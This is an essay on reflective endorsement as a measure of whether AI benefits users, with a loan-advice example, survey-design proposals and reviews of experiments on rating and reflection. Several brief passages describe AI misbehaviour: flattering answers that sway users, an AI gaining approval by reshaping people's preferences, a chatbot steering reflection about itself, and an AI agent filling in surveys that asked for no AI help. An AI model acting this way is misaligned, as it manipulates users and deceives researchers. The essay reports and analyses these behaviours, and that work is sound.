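| Prompt to the loan user | What she can compare the answers with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Think carefully before you rate" | Whatever she already knows | She may not know what to look for |
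| "Wait before you rate" | Whatever she already knows | She may spend the time on B's argument |
| "Explain which answer you prefer" | Her own reaction | Headings and tone are easy reasons to give |
| "Here is an AI's case against answer A" | Another persuasive text | It may weaken her trust in the better answer |
| "Answer the question yourself first" | Her own answer | It may be a guess |
| "Work out a year's interest on the loan and on the savings" | £350 and £200 | Someone has to know that this is the right comparison |

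Asking users to answer the question themselves first is partly a check on the AI's answer and partly just more thought. A user who understands interest will notice that answer B disagrees with her, but one who guesses that she should keep her savings will find that B agrees, and its confident tone may strengthen her mistake. The instruction to calculate the interest is more reliable, but it works only for questions the designer anticipated. A rating site that covers every topic can't write such an instruction for each one, though it could link to a trustworthy source or offer a calculator.

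Another approach is to remove the distraction instead of asking people to resist it. A site could show both answers without headings or compliments, using rewrites like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues. This wouldn't correct the interest, and the rewriting could introduce new mistakes, but the false claim would have less around it to make it look impressive.

No calculation shows which advice suits her, but before reading B's compliment she could still write down what matters to her, such as the least cash she would feel safe with. If she writes £1,000, she will see that answer A leaves her with nothing in the bank. She may then choose B for a good reason, knowing that its arithmetic is wrong, or reject both answers and ask about paying off £4,000 of the loan.

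## Should the judgment given after reflection count for more?

A user who writes down the least cash she would feel safe with brings a lasting concern into what would otherwise be a quick vote on an AI's answer. A survey could try to do the same for AI in general, using people's opinions of an AI after reflection to measure whether it benefited them. This works well when reflection supplies a fact or concern that people had missed, but less well when the survey only asks them to think again, because the request can change what they prefer. People's judgments just after giving reasons can also conflict with their judgments weeks later, and either could count as their considered judgments.

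### What exactly is reflective endorsement?

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of an AI interaction after careful reflection. The person makes the judgment herself, so no expert has to decide what is good for her.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the main reason for wanting such a measure. People sometimes regret what pleased them at the time, and sometimes come to approve of what felt like a burden. A developer who counts only the ratings people give during a conversation misses these later judgments. The user with the loan may enjoy the compliment in answer B today but resent the £150 that the answer costs her over the year.

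Kanwal and Tran also give a formal version. They describe an interaction as a sequence of steps, from time 0 to a final time $T$, and call the whole sequence a trajectory, $\tau$:

$$\tau = (x_0, \theta_0, b_0, a_0, m_0, \ldots, x_T, \theta_T, b_T)$$

| Symbol | Meaning | For the loan user |
|---|---|---|
| $x_t$ | The state of the world at time $t$ | She has £5,000 in savings and owes £5,000 |
| $\theta_t$ | Her preferences, from passing wants to lasting values | How much she minds debt and worries about emergencies |
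| $b_t$ | Her beliefs about the world | What she thinks the account will earn |
| $a_t$ | What the AI does | It recommends keeping the savings |
| $m_t$ | How the interaction is set up | Two answers side by side, one with headings |

The trajectory is acceptable if

$$J_{\text{refl}}(\tau) = D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $D_{\text{refl}}$ is how dissatisfied she would be looking back on the whole trajectory with her final preferences, $\theta_T$. It is high if she would then prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The cost assigned to the trajectory, $J_{\text{refl}}$, is in this case $D_{\text{refl}}$ itself, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction allowed.

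In their definition, Kanwal and Tran don't say how to find $D_{\text{refl}}$, which parts of the trajectory count as things that could have gone differently, or what to do if her wants and her values disagree at time $T$. They don't set $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ or $T$ either. They say that such choices involve value judgments, and mention alternatives such as requiring her approval over a whole period.

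The result can depend on the choice of $T$. Suppose she follows answer B and keeps her savings. In a survey, she scores that outcome from 0 to 10, then scores how things would have gone if she had paid off the loan. Let $D_{\text{refl}}$ be the number of points by which the second score exceeds the first, or zero if it doesn't, and let the limit be 1. The scores are invented.

| When the survey asks | Keeping the savings | Paying off the loan | $D_{\text{refl}}$ | Within the limit? |
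|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same day, after she writes her reasons | 8 | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| A year later, if nothing has gone wrong | 5 | 8 | 3 | No |
| A year later, if her car has broken down | 9 | 4 | 0 | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in luck. Luck would average out in a survey of thousands of users, but whoever runs it would still have to choose whether to ask them on the same day or a year later.

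In the formula, $\theta_T$ is whatever the person prefers at time $T$, however little she has thought about it. "Reflective" here therefore means little more than looking back, and a ten-second answer over the phone would qualify. Kanwal and Tran treat benefit as a separate quantity, the person's true well-being over the whole trajectory, and endorsement as one of several limits on how an AI may pursue it. Reporting endorsement in a survey as the benefit itself is a stronger claim than theirs, since people can approve of a conversation that did them little good.

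### Do quick ratings miss what people value?

The argument for giving the later judgment more weight has three premises and a conclusion.

1. People have values that their momentary ratings miss.
2. Reflection brings those values out.
3. A survey's reflection prompt produces that kind of reflection.
4. So the rating people give after the prompt is a better measure of whether the AI benefited them.

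There is good evidence that people's momentary choices miss things they care about. Kanwal and Tran describe a randomised experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook reported greater well-being. They also cite research on present bias, which shows that people often plan to wait for the larger of two distant rewards but take the smaller one when it is about to arrive. People also rate flattering answers highly even when the flattery makes them less willing to repair a relationship.

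But a considered judgment can also miss things. The loan user may decide on reflection that a sensible person pays off her debts, and leave out how badly she sleeps when her account is empty. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values, and point out that it is unclear which should take priority when they conflict. If reflection mostly brings out people's ideals, the later rating may just be incomplete in a different way.

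### Does reflection find values or create them?

The claim that reflection reveals people's values assumes that those values already existed. Experiments published in 1971 by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic give reason to doubt this. People chose between two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. Many chose the safer bet but asked a higher price to sell the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

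If people had a stored ranking of the two bets and reported it, both questions should have produced the same order. A common explanation for the difference is that naming a price draws attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people often construct a preference when asked for it, using whatever the question brings to mind. Preferences also shift when only the wording changes. Kanwal and Tran mention the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though the numbers are equivalent.

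In Kanwal and Tran's notation, a survey's reflection prompt is part of $m_t$, the set-up of the interaction. This set-up helps determine $\theta_T$, the preferences the person uses to judge everything. That is awkward for reflective endorsement, because the survey helps create the standard it then uses.

Asking people for a judgment probably changes their opinions more on some questions than on others. Kanwal and Tran report that making a choice changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were already weak or uncertain. Someone who has hated owing money for twenty years is likely to say so however the question is worded, but she may have no opinion on whether a chatbot should open with a compliment until someone asks her.

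A preference can also be constructed without being arbitrary. A household budget doesn't exist until someone draws it up, but some budgets suit the household better than others. On these grounds, reflection can be defended as a better way to build a preference rather than a way to uncover a hidden truth, but that claim needs its own evidence.

### What would good reflection require?

Philosophers have long tried to define a person's good by what she would want under better conditions. Henry Sidgwick considered defining it as what she would desire if she accurately foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of her options. Richard Brandt (1979) called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. His example is a dehydrated traveller who craves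 milk, even though milk would make him feel worse. If he knew this, he would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead.

These accounts support correcting people's factual mistakes before asking what they think, which is different from asking them to think for longer. However long the loan user thinks, her approval isn't an informed desire if she still believes answer B's false claim.

Critics doubt that the facts alone determine what an informed person would want. David Velleman (1988) objected to Brandt that people can represent the same facts in different ways, which affect their desires differently. A researcher could tell the loan user that keeping her savings wastes £150 a year, or that £150 a year buys her access to £5,000 in an emergency. Both descriptions are accurate, but she might reach a different considered judgment depending on which one she was given.

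David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that anyone could be fully informed in the required sense. Knowing what a life is like may require living it, and living one life can leave a person unable to appreciate another as those who live it do. Someone who did know what all these lives are like might differ so much from the actual person that her opinion would carry no special authority. This objection matters less for surveys, where respondents need only a few relevant facts.

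Other philosophers consider a person's attitude to her own desires. Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued that people have desires about which of their desires should move them. A smoker may want a cigarette but also want not to act on that desire. On this view, the loan user's judgment counts for more if she wants to be moved by the desire that produced it. Gary Watson (1975) replied that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and asked why it should take priority. If the answer is that she would endorse that higher desire on further reflection, the same question arises about that reflection.

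Political scientists have tried to put the idea of considered judgment into practice. In a deliberative poll, developed by James Fishkin, a representative sample of people state their opinions, learn about an issue, discuss it, and answer again. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that the second answers describe what the public would think after deliberating, and can't be attributed to the millions who didn't take part. Similarly, if a thousand users approve of a chatbot less after half an hour of guided reflection, their answers describe a hypothetical public that has reflected in the same way. The chatbot's other users haven't done so, and may feel the same about it as before.

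### After giving reasons, or after time has passed?

Even if judgments made after careful reflection deserve more weight, a survey's prompt may not make people reflect carefully. The poster study shows that two kinds of "reflection" can lead to different judgments.

A survey right after the women in the reasons group explained their tastes would have shown them slightly keener on their chosen posters than the control group was on theirs, but a survey some weeks later would have shown them less satisfied than the control group. The surveys would give opposite results about which group was better off, though both results could be called considered judgments. In the formal version, the surveys would differ only in $T$.

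Wilson and colleagues treated the women's later satisfaction as the standard and concluded that giving reasons had misled people. But the researcher who phoned the women didn't ask them to explain their later answers, so the experiment evaluated reasoned judgments against quick ones.

A defender of reasoned judgment could reject that standard, because the women may have thought more clearly in the laboratory, and their later answers may have reflected a passing mood or what their friends had said about the poster. This objection isn't very convincing for posters, since the point of a poster is to enjoy living with it. It is more convincing for a decision such as reporting a colleague's fraud, which someone may regret because it was unpleasant while still believing it was right.

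Reasoning and waiting can also lead to different errors. Reasoning can favour whatever is easiest to put into words, while a judgment given after a wait may differ because of chance or forgetting. Readers of a survey can't tell from the phrase "on reflection" which of these errors to worry about, so the survey report must include how long people waited and what they were asked to do.

### Can a chatbot help people work out what they value?

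A conversation might guide people's reflection better than a single written prompt, which may leave them to follow whatever comes to mind. Blair, Larson and Law (2024) built a chatbot for this purpose in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) reports the same two studies, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

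In the first study, 21 people at the University of Waterloo judged whether a character in a computer simulation behaved respectfully. The character collected apples and rubbish on a grid divided into four orchards, its own and three belonging to neighbours. Each participant watched a few varied examples and explained in one to three sentences whether the character was respectful. The chatbot then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others, such as whether the character picked up rubbish or took its neighbours' apples. The participant responded and could judge the examples again. Finally, the chatbot asked about an example that was hard for it to classify.

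A language model used the conversation to predict how the same person would label new examples. In the second study, nine people went through a similar process for dilemmas in which a self-driving car can't avoid killing someone.

| Basis for the prediction | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 68% | 65% |
| Conversation without the reflective part | 59% | 53% |
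| Difference (95% confidence interval) | 9 points (5 to 13) | 12 points (4 to 27) |

The figures for respect average the accuracy on respectful and disrespectful examples, so guessing would score 50%.

Blair and colleagues conclude that structured reflection helps, but they had no group that labelled the examples without reflecting first. According to the 2024 paper, the comparison model used the same participants' answers from before the reflective part, and every participant labelled the test examples after the whole conversation. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with the labels people gave after reflecting with the chatbot. If the chatbot convinced someone that picking up rubbish was a sign of respect, she would probably have said so in the conversation and then labelled the examples accordingly. Using her reflective answers would then improve the prediction of her labels, whether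 or not her new idea of respect was better than her old one.

In interviews, at least five of the 21 participants said that the chatbot's suggestions had made them reconsider or revise their definition of respect. Others started with a simple rule, such as staying in one's own orchard, and added to it as they saw more examples. Both kinds of change could be improvements. But if the chatbot had suggested different features, these people might have ended up with different definitions. Researchers could test this by choosing the suggestions at random and checking whether people's later labels followed them.

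People changing their minds probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because only seven people in the first study and one in the second judged the examples again. Blair and colleagues infer that reflection can help people express a view even when it doesn't change that view. That is plausible, but the model may also have done better because the full conversation contained more information about each person.

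Plain labels sometimes predicted a person's judgments better than reflection did. For the car dilemmas, a small statistical model trained on 30 of a person's own labels predicted the rest with 79% accuracy, compared with 65% for the reflective conversation. For respect, the same kind of model reached only 59%. The conversation needed far fewer examples, about four to six per person. That saves people's time, but it doesn't show that reflection improves their judgment.

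### What did AI-guided reflection change?

A much larger experiment did include people who hadn't reflected. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,173 Americans to prepare for a discussion in one of three ways. Each participant read neutral facts about one policy: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to keep public health insurance, or letting the police use live facial recognition. They stated their opinion on a seven-point scale and then prepared for seven minutes.

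One group talked to an AI instructed to be neutral and to help them examine their own view. Another group reflected alone, in writing, on the same three questions: what they thought and why, what they knew and what they were assuming, and how someone who disagreed might argue. The control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then gave their opinion again, discussed the policy for ten minutes in three-person text chats, and gave their opinion a final time.

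A language model scored the 391 discussions on an established index, which gives higher scores for behavior such as justifying claims, respecting counterarguments and looking for agreement. Groups that had talked to the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control groups, enough to put about 62% of them above the median control group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference compared with watching the video. The benefit of talking to the AI appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

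This is decent evidence that guided reflection can improve a conversation, but weaker evidence that people's opinions improved. The index measures how people argue, and someone can argue respectfully and at length for a bad policy. The same model, gemma-4-31b-it, both guided the reflection and scored the discussions, so people may have picked up habits that this model scores highly. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another model and against human judgments of 108 messages, and report good agreement, which reduces this concern.

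The participants' opinions certainly changed.

| | Talked to the AI | Reflected alone | Watched the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their score while preparing | 30.1% | 23.0% | 17.4% |
| Switched between for, neutral and against while preparing | 13.8% | 7.4% | 6.4% |
| Average movement while preparing (points) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Average movement over the whole experiment (points) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

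About one in six people in the video group changed their score after watching seven minutes of irrelevant video, much as people's ratings of AI answers change on a retest. In the group that talked to the AI, 30% changed their score, so the AI accounts for only about 13 of those percentage points.

The last row suggests that the AI mostly made changes happen earlier. People who had watched the video moved more during the discussion than those who had talked to the AI, and about as far in total. Li and colleagues suspect that talking to the AI had already given people part of what they would have got from talking to each other.

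Compared with the video group, people who reflected alone felt they understood the policy less well but took slightly more extreme positions on it. Fernbach and colleagues (2013) had found that when people try to explain step by step how a policy would work, they realise how little they know and become more moderate. Here, people were less confident in their understanding but not more moderate. Li and colleagues didn't correct these secondary results for multiple comparisons, and the result for extremity was only just significant (p = .041), so it may be a fluke. If it is real, a survey that asks people to reflect alone in a text box could make their opinions firmer and then report them as more considered.

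### Did the AI steer people?

Revel and Pénigaud, whose proposal for AI "reflectors" inspired the experiment, ask how a system can prompt people to reflect without pushing them towards a particular view. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the AI not to argue for or against the policy, praise or criticise anyone's opinion, or make people less extreme. They take the similar movement in all three groups over the whole experiment as a sign that the AI didn't systematically steer anyone. The overall direction of change didn't differ between the groups either.

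Those comparisons include a ten-minute discussion with other people, which could have weakened the AI's influence. People who answer a survey about a chatbot usually have no such discussion, so the relevant moment is straight after the AI conversation, when people who had talked to the AI had changed their opinions the most.

Besides asking questions, the AI could also point out assumptions and introduce a competing consideration, and it was instructed to summarise the person's view at the end. Each of these requires the AI to choose what to include. If it mentions the cost of emergencies to the loan user but not the interest, it has influenced her without taking a side. Li and colleagues accept that even a carefully designed neutral AI could steer people subtly, and they call for developers to publish their prompts and for further audits.

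The risk would be greater if a company used its own chatbot to guide people's reflection on whether that chatbot had helped them. The company would have a stake in the result, and the chatbot might easily remind people of what went well. The experiment can't show how serious this risk is, because its AI had no connection with any of the three policies.

### What can defenders of reflection reply?

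Quick ratings are steered too. Answer B's headings and compliment had influenced the loan user before any survey asked her to reflect. Revel and Pénigaud make a similar point about opinion polls, which also shape the opinions they are meant to record. If every way of asking has some influence, it makes sense to choose that influence carefully and describe it openly. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the quick rating as the person's real opinion, but it doesn't show that the reflective rating is the real one.

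Defenders can also combine endorsement with other safeguards, as Kanwal and Tran do. Endorsement on its own has an obvious loophole, since an AI could satisfy it by changing people until they approve. Kanwal and Tran therefore limit how far an AI may shift someone's preferences:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_\theta(t) \le B, \qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}$$

Here $\Delta_\theta(t)$ is the distance between the preferences people would have on average at time $t$ with the AI and those they would have under a baseline, such as a human tutor or very little intervention. $B$ limits the total shift, and $\delta_{\max}$ limits the shift at any one time. Another rule is that an AI's influence must not be expected to make the factual beliefs that shape people's preferences less accurate.

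The rule about beliefs works well for answer B. Suppose the loan user correctly expected her savings to earn £200, and answer B convinces her that they will earn £400. Her error grows from zero to £200, so answer B breaks the rule even if she approves of it for the rest of her life.

The limit on influence is harder to apply. Nobody can observe what a person would have wanted without the AI, so researchers would have to estimate it from a comparison group. The limit also applies equally to good and bad influence, and Kanwal and Tran concede that a baseline of no intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. An alternative, of the kind Carroll and colleagues proposed, is to require that the AI's conduct be at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Doing nothing always meets this requirement,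 so in practice an AI that follows it might often do nothing.

The most modest defence of reflective endorsement is that it is one useful measurement among several. Revel and Pénigaud say that AI summaries of public opinion should serve as compasses, showing possible directions without fixing the route, and a survey could treat considered judgments the same way. If the loan user approves of the advice today, after learning what the interest comes to, and again in a year, it would be strange to insist that the advice had failed her. If she approves only right after writing down her reasons, the survey has recorded one opinion she can hold about the advice, and there is no good reason to rank it above the others.

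## How should a survey ask for considered judgments of AI?

A survey should ask for a quick overall judgment before a considered one, because writing reasons or scoring separate qualities can change how people rate the whole answer, and by then it is too late to collect the quick judgment. Testing whether considered judgments of AI answers are also better would take a randomised experiment with roughly a hundred raters in each group. The experiment would also have to deal with people who quit when asked to write and people who get an AI to write for them.

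### Six groups of raters

Suppose researchers collect several hundred pairs of AI answers and plant a mistake in one answer of each pair, like the false claim about interest in answer B. Each rater judges ten pairs drawn at random. A computer then assigns raters at random to six groups.

| Group | What raters do | Compare with | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate judgment | Read both answers and choose | – | This is the baseline |
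| Delay only | Read both answers, do an unrelated task, then choose | Immediate judgment | The effect of extra time |
| Reasons first | Write what they like and dislike about each answer, then choose | Delay only | The effect of giving reasons, apart from the time it takes |
| Considering the opposite | Write why the answer they favour may be the worse one, then choose | Reasons first | Whether it matters which side the reasons support |
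| Plain retest | Choose for all ten pairs, then go through them and choose again | – | How often people switch without a prompt |
| Rating first, reasons after | Choose for all ten pairs, then explain each choice and choose again | Plain retest | Whether explaining a choice makes people change it |

The delay should last about as long as the writing takes, which researchers can measure in a pilot. A delay until the next day would test something different, because people could also forget what they had read. Raters in every group should have both answers on the screen when they choose.

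Raters who explain their choices afterwards must finish all ten pairs before they learn about the explanations. If they explained each choice as they made it, they would expect to justify the rest. Without a retest group, researchers could mistake ordinary switching for an effect of the explanations. Raters will see their earlier choices when they explain them, so the retest group should see its earlier choices too.

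### Why choose the standard of quality in advance?

For these pairs, the obvious standard is how often raters choose the answer without the mistake. The researchers should publish their choice of standard in a dated plan before collecting data.

If researchers don't choose a standard for judging the ratings in advance, they could check several and report whichever gave the most striking result. If a prompt has no effect and they test it against five unrelated standards at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - .95^5$, or about 23%. Real standards overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Standards can also conflict, so researchers could report the one that supported their existing view of the prompt.

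For questions of preference, the standard could be how satisfied raters are a month later with the one answer they chose to keep. The plan should specify the timing and wording of the satisfaction question, since either could change the result.

### How many raters would it take?

In the lawyers' experiment, a single comparison picked the intended better answer about 67% of the time, so that is a reasonable starting point. Suppose a prompt would be worth using if it raised this to 75%. The number of independent judgments needed in each group is roughly

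$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (.221 + .188)}{.08^2} \approx 500$$

Here $p_1$ is .67 and $p_2$ is .75. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size.

Ten judgments by one rater are not independent, because someone who overrates long answers will make the same mistake repeatedly. If each rater gives $m$ judgments and any two of them have a correlation of $\rho$, researchers must multiply the number of judgments they would need if all were independent by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten judgments per rater and a correlation of .1, this factor is 1.9, so each group needs 950 judgments from 95 raters instead of 500 from 50.

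| Judgments per rater | Judgments needed per group | Raters needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 700 | 140 |
| 10 | 950 | 95 |
| 20 | 1,450 | 73 |
| 50 | 2,950 | 59 |

Each additional judgment per rater helps less than the one before, and a group needs more than 50 people however many pairs each person judges. The jam study had 49 participants, or about 25 per group. With groups of that size and ten pairs per person, an experiment would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise from 67% to 75%. This doesn't refute the jam study, which found a much larger difference on another measure, but its sample size is a poor guide for a new experiment.

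The correlation of .1 is a guess that a pilot should check. If it is .2, each group would need 140 raters. Testing five comparisons would also take about 140 raters per group if each used a stricter 1% significance level to keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5%.

The immediate, retest and reasons-after groups all do the same thing until they finish their first choices. Researchers can save money by combining those choices into one large baseline, if they specify this in advance. About 61 raters per group would then be enough to compare any one prompt with the baseline, though comparing two prompts with each other would still take 95 per group.

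Later satisfaction is harder to study, because each person gives only one rating of the answer she kept. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 follow-up respondents per group, compared with 20 in the poster study.

### Does writing first change the rating?

Companies that run review sites must also choose whether to ask for a written review or a score first. In *Intuition First or Reflection Before Judgment?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to recall a satisfying or disappointing meal and randomly assigned them to rate it from 1 to 5 either before or after writing a review of at least 30 words. After exclusions, the first experiment had 219 participants and the second had 232.

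| Average rating | Rated first | Wrote first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying meal, first experiment | 4.86 | 4.21 |
| Satisfying meal, second experiment | 4.76 | 4.31 |
| Disappointing meal, first experiment | 1.87 | 2.24 |
| Disappointing meal, second experiment | 1.69 | 2.01 |

Writing a review before rating made the ratings more moderate. In the first experiment, the gap between good and bad meals shrank from three points to two. Something similar happened when students evaluated every fact about a course. The cause could be the same if writing a 30-word review makes people remember a good dessert at a bad restaurant. We can't tell whether the moderate ratings were more accurate, because nobody checked them against anything.

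At least one reported figure must also be wrong. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.92 for ratings that averaged 4.86, but with that average on a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can't exceed about 0.74. The result needs independent replication. The researchers also found more extreme ratings on Yelp, where people rate first, than on Letterboxd, where they write first. But Yelp mostly covers local businesses and Letterboxd covers films, so the order may not explain the difference.

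Mehr and Simmons (2024), in *How Does Rating Specific Features of an Experience Alter Consumers' Overall Evaluations*, got a different result with a text box. Almost 1,500 people rated imagined stays in rented homes, and some also had to write a short review. Those who wrote a review rated flawed stays about a quarter of a star lower than people who only gave ratings, and rated good stays about the same. More people dropped out of the writing group, which may explain the difference. We can't reliably predict from the two studies how an open question will shift a rating, so a developer who compares this year's survey with last year's should keep the questions in the same order.

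The wording of the open question may also matter. In a field experiment in *Mere Measurement "Plus"*, a chain of shops began some customers' surveys by asking what had gone well. Over the next year, those customers spent 8.25% more than surveyed customers who weren't asked. This could be a problem if researchers judge a rating by how well it predicts later behaviour, because a prompt that asks only for good points could change that behaviour as well as the rating.

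### Does rating the parts change the rating of the whole?

Mehr and Simmons ran ten experiments on how people rate experiences, including restaurants, rented homes and a small online gallery of paintings. People rated an experience with a clear fault about 0.3 stars higher overall, on a five-star scale, if they also rated its separate aspects. Uniformly good experiences got the same overall ratings either way.

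Asking only about the worst aspects also raised the overall rating, while asking only about the best ones usually didn't, so being reminded of what went well doesn't seem to explain the effect. Mehr and Simmons conclude that people dislike marking something down twice for the same fault. For example, a diner who has already given the service one star can then rate the whole evening more generously.

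The more generous ratings were also less informative about what people intended to do. In an experiment with 1,991 people, the overall rating of a restaurant correlated .67 with willingness to visit or recommend it when people gave only that rating, and .56 when they also rated individual aspects of it. The restaurants were imaginary, so the experiment couldn't measure actual visits.

Nobody in these experiments rated an AI answer, but the loan user could easily do the same. She might give answer B one star for accuracy and then three stars overall, where she would otherwise have given two. Putting the overall question at the top of the page wouldn't prevent this, because it was already there in most of these experiments. The effect appeared even when people only knew they would rate the parts on a later page. It is safest to put the overall question on its own page and not mention the later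 questions.

Other studies broadly agree. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found, in hotel reviews and a randomised experiment, that people who rated more attributes gave higher and less extreme overall ratings. Thau and colleagues, whose experiment is in the AEA RCT Registry, surveyed 458 recipients of Danish government grants. The half who answered the overall question first were less satisfied than the half who first rated specific services. This difference was larger than the effect of an embezzlement scandal at the agency during the study. Schul and Schiff (1993), in *Measuring satisfaction with organizations*, suggest that people asked the overall question first mainly recall complaints, while specific questions remind them of both good and bad points.

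Question order doesn't always matter this much. The blog Replication Index cites a 2005 meta-analysis by Schimmack and Oishi that found earlier questions had only a small and inconsistent effect on people's ratings of their own well-being. People probably have more settled opinions about their lives than about a chatbot answer they read a minute ago, so ratings of AI may be easier to shift, though this is an inference.

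### People who leave when they have to write

Even an optional text box has a drawback. Luebker (2021, *How Much is a Box?*) ran an experiment with 22,306 visitors to a German salary comparison site. The survey asked whether they would recommend their occupation to a young person, and some visitors also saw a small box where they could give their reasons.

Putting the comment box on the same page as the question lost about 370 answers to that question and led about 10 people to abandon the survey for every 100 meaningful comments collected. Putting it on the next page led about 20 people to abandon the survey for every 100 comments. These visitors were waiting for their salary results, so they may have been unusually impatient. But people skip open questions in ordinary surveys too. Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates* reports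 an average nonresponse rate of about 18% for open questions in its online panel, compared with 1% to 2% for questions with fixed options.

Dropout can make a useless prompt look effective. Suppose 60 of every 100 raters are careful and choose the better answer 80% of the time, while the other 40 guess. Together they are right 68% of the time. If half of the guessers leave when they have to write reasons, the remaining 80 raters are right 72.5% of the time, although the prompt hasn't improved anyone's judgment. This 4.5-point increase is more than half of the eight-point rise the experiment is designed to detect.

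Respondents who stay may write very little. Of the 1,127 comments Luebker collected, 133 were meaningless, such as "hello" or random letters, and many of the rest were as short as "poorly paid". A short comment can still give a real reason, so length is a poor test of whether someone reflected.

### People who have an AI write their reasons

Length has become an even worse test now that people can paste in text from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 Americans about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using AI, or whose copying and pasting suggested it. They flagged 8% of those who took the basic survey on Prolific, a website many academics use to recruit participants, and 83.7% of those who took it on Mechanical Turk.

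Each figure comes from about 50 people, so the true rate on Prolific could be from about 3% to 19%. Earlier estimates also vary widely. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used AI for a summarising task. Rilla and colleagues saw up to 45% of participants copy or paste text, which doesn't prove that they used AI.

On one question, the answers suspected of being AI-generated were longer than the others (a median of 31 words compared with 12) and covered four themes instead of one. If a survey measured reflection by the depth of people's reasons, these answers would rank among the most thoughtful. Yet only 67.4% of the people who submitted them answered a simple reading question correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. They were also no faster than other people, so removing very quick responses wouldn't filter them out.

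If a reasons prompt has no effect on people who let an AI write for them, a real improvement of eight points would shrink to 7.4 points at Prolific's rate of AI use and to 1.3 points at Mechanical Turk's. No realistic sample size could make up for the drop on Mechanical Turk.

Xu and Malkin tried two ways to stop survey participants from using AI. When they asked people on Prolific not to use it, the share they flagged as using AI fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance. When they blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29.4% of people gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question, and at least 27.5% may still have used AI. They recommend letting people paste but recording it, and asking at the end whether they used AI. A survey that asks raters to quote from an AI answer would have to count only text pasted from elsewhere as a sign of AI use.

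Software that fills in a whole survey by itself is a newer threat. Xu and Malkin found no sign of it in their 2025 survey responses, but they tested three such agents in February 2026. Perplexity's agent finished the basic survey ten times out of ten when simply asked to fill it in, Claude five times and Gemini never. When the survey asked for answers without AI help, Claude refused in all 30 attempts and Perplexity's agent finished seven. These figures may already be out of date because agents change quickly, and people can also give them craftier instructions.

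Dropping suspected AI users only from the writing groups would create a new bias, because raters who just click on an answer leave no text to check. One solution is to give everyone the same short writing task, on an unrelated subject, before assigning them to groups. This would identify most people who won't write, or who paste in an AI's text, before they could make the groups unequal. The results would then apply only to people willing to write a few sentences, which is a limitation for a survey of all users. Researchers should also let people vote without giving reasons, and count those votes in the group to which each person was assigned.

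### What should a survey ask now?

Until someone runs such an experiment, the best approach depends on the kind of question and who is answering it. A survey can at least ask raters separately which answer is more accurate and which suits them better. Since either question could influence the other, half the raters should get them in the opposite order.

| Question and rater | What to ask | Evidence |
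|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary user | Find the claim in each answer most likely to be wrong, check it with a source or calculator, then choose | Indirect. Opposing reasons improved people's confidence on trivia, and quotations improved ratings of web pages |
| Accuracy, expert | Choose the better answer overall, then quote the passage that decided it | Partly direct. Lawyers compared AI answers better than they scored them, though length may explain much of this. Nobody has tested the quotation |
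| Suitability, user judging her own conversation | Choose without giving reasons, then answer the same question again some weeks later | Indirect on the harm from reasons, which comes mainly from posters, jam and courses. Direct on how often choices change, but from only ten people |
| Suitability, expert judging for someone else | Say what the user needs to know, and leave the choice to her | Mostly inference. An AI judge often got users' preferences wrong, but human experts might do better |

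An expert judging something for herself, such as a designer choosing between two AI-made logos, can probably give reasons with less risk to her judgment than a beginner can, though the evidence for this is weak.

A developer who wants to add a reflection prompt to a survey right away can show it to a random half of the respondents. The other half's ratings can be compared with earlier surveys, and the difference between the halves will show how the prompt affects scores. If some of the AI answers contain planted mistakes, the survey will also begin to show whether the prompt helps people catch them.
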